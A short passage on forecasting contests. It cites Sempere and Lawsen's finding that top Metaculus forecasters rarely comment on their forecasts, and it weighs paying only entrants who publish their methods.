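Prizes of any kind can discourage entrants from sharing what they know. Sempere and Lawsen found that the top ten forecasters on Metaculus typically commented on about 9% of the questions they answered. One of the ten reported commenting less over time, especially in contests with cash prizes. A host that wants to learn how the best entrants made their forecasts could pay only those who publish their methods, although trading firms with profitable models might then stay away.
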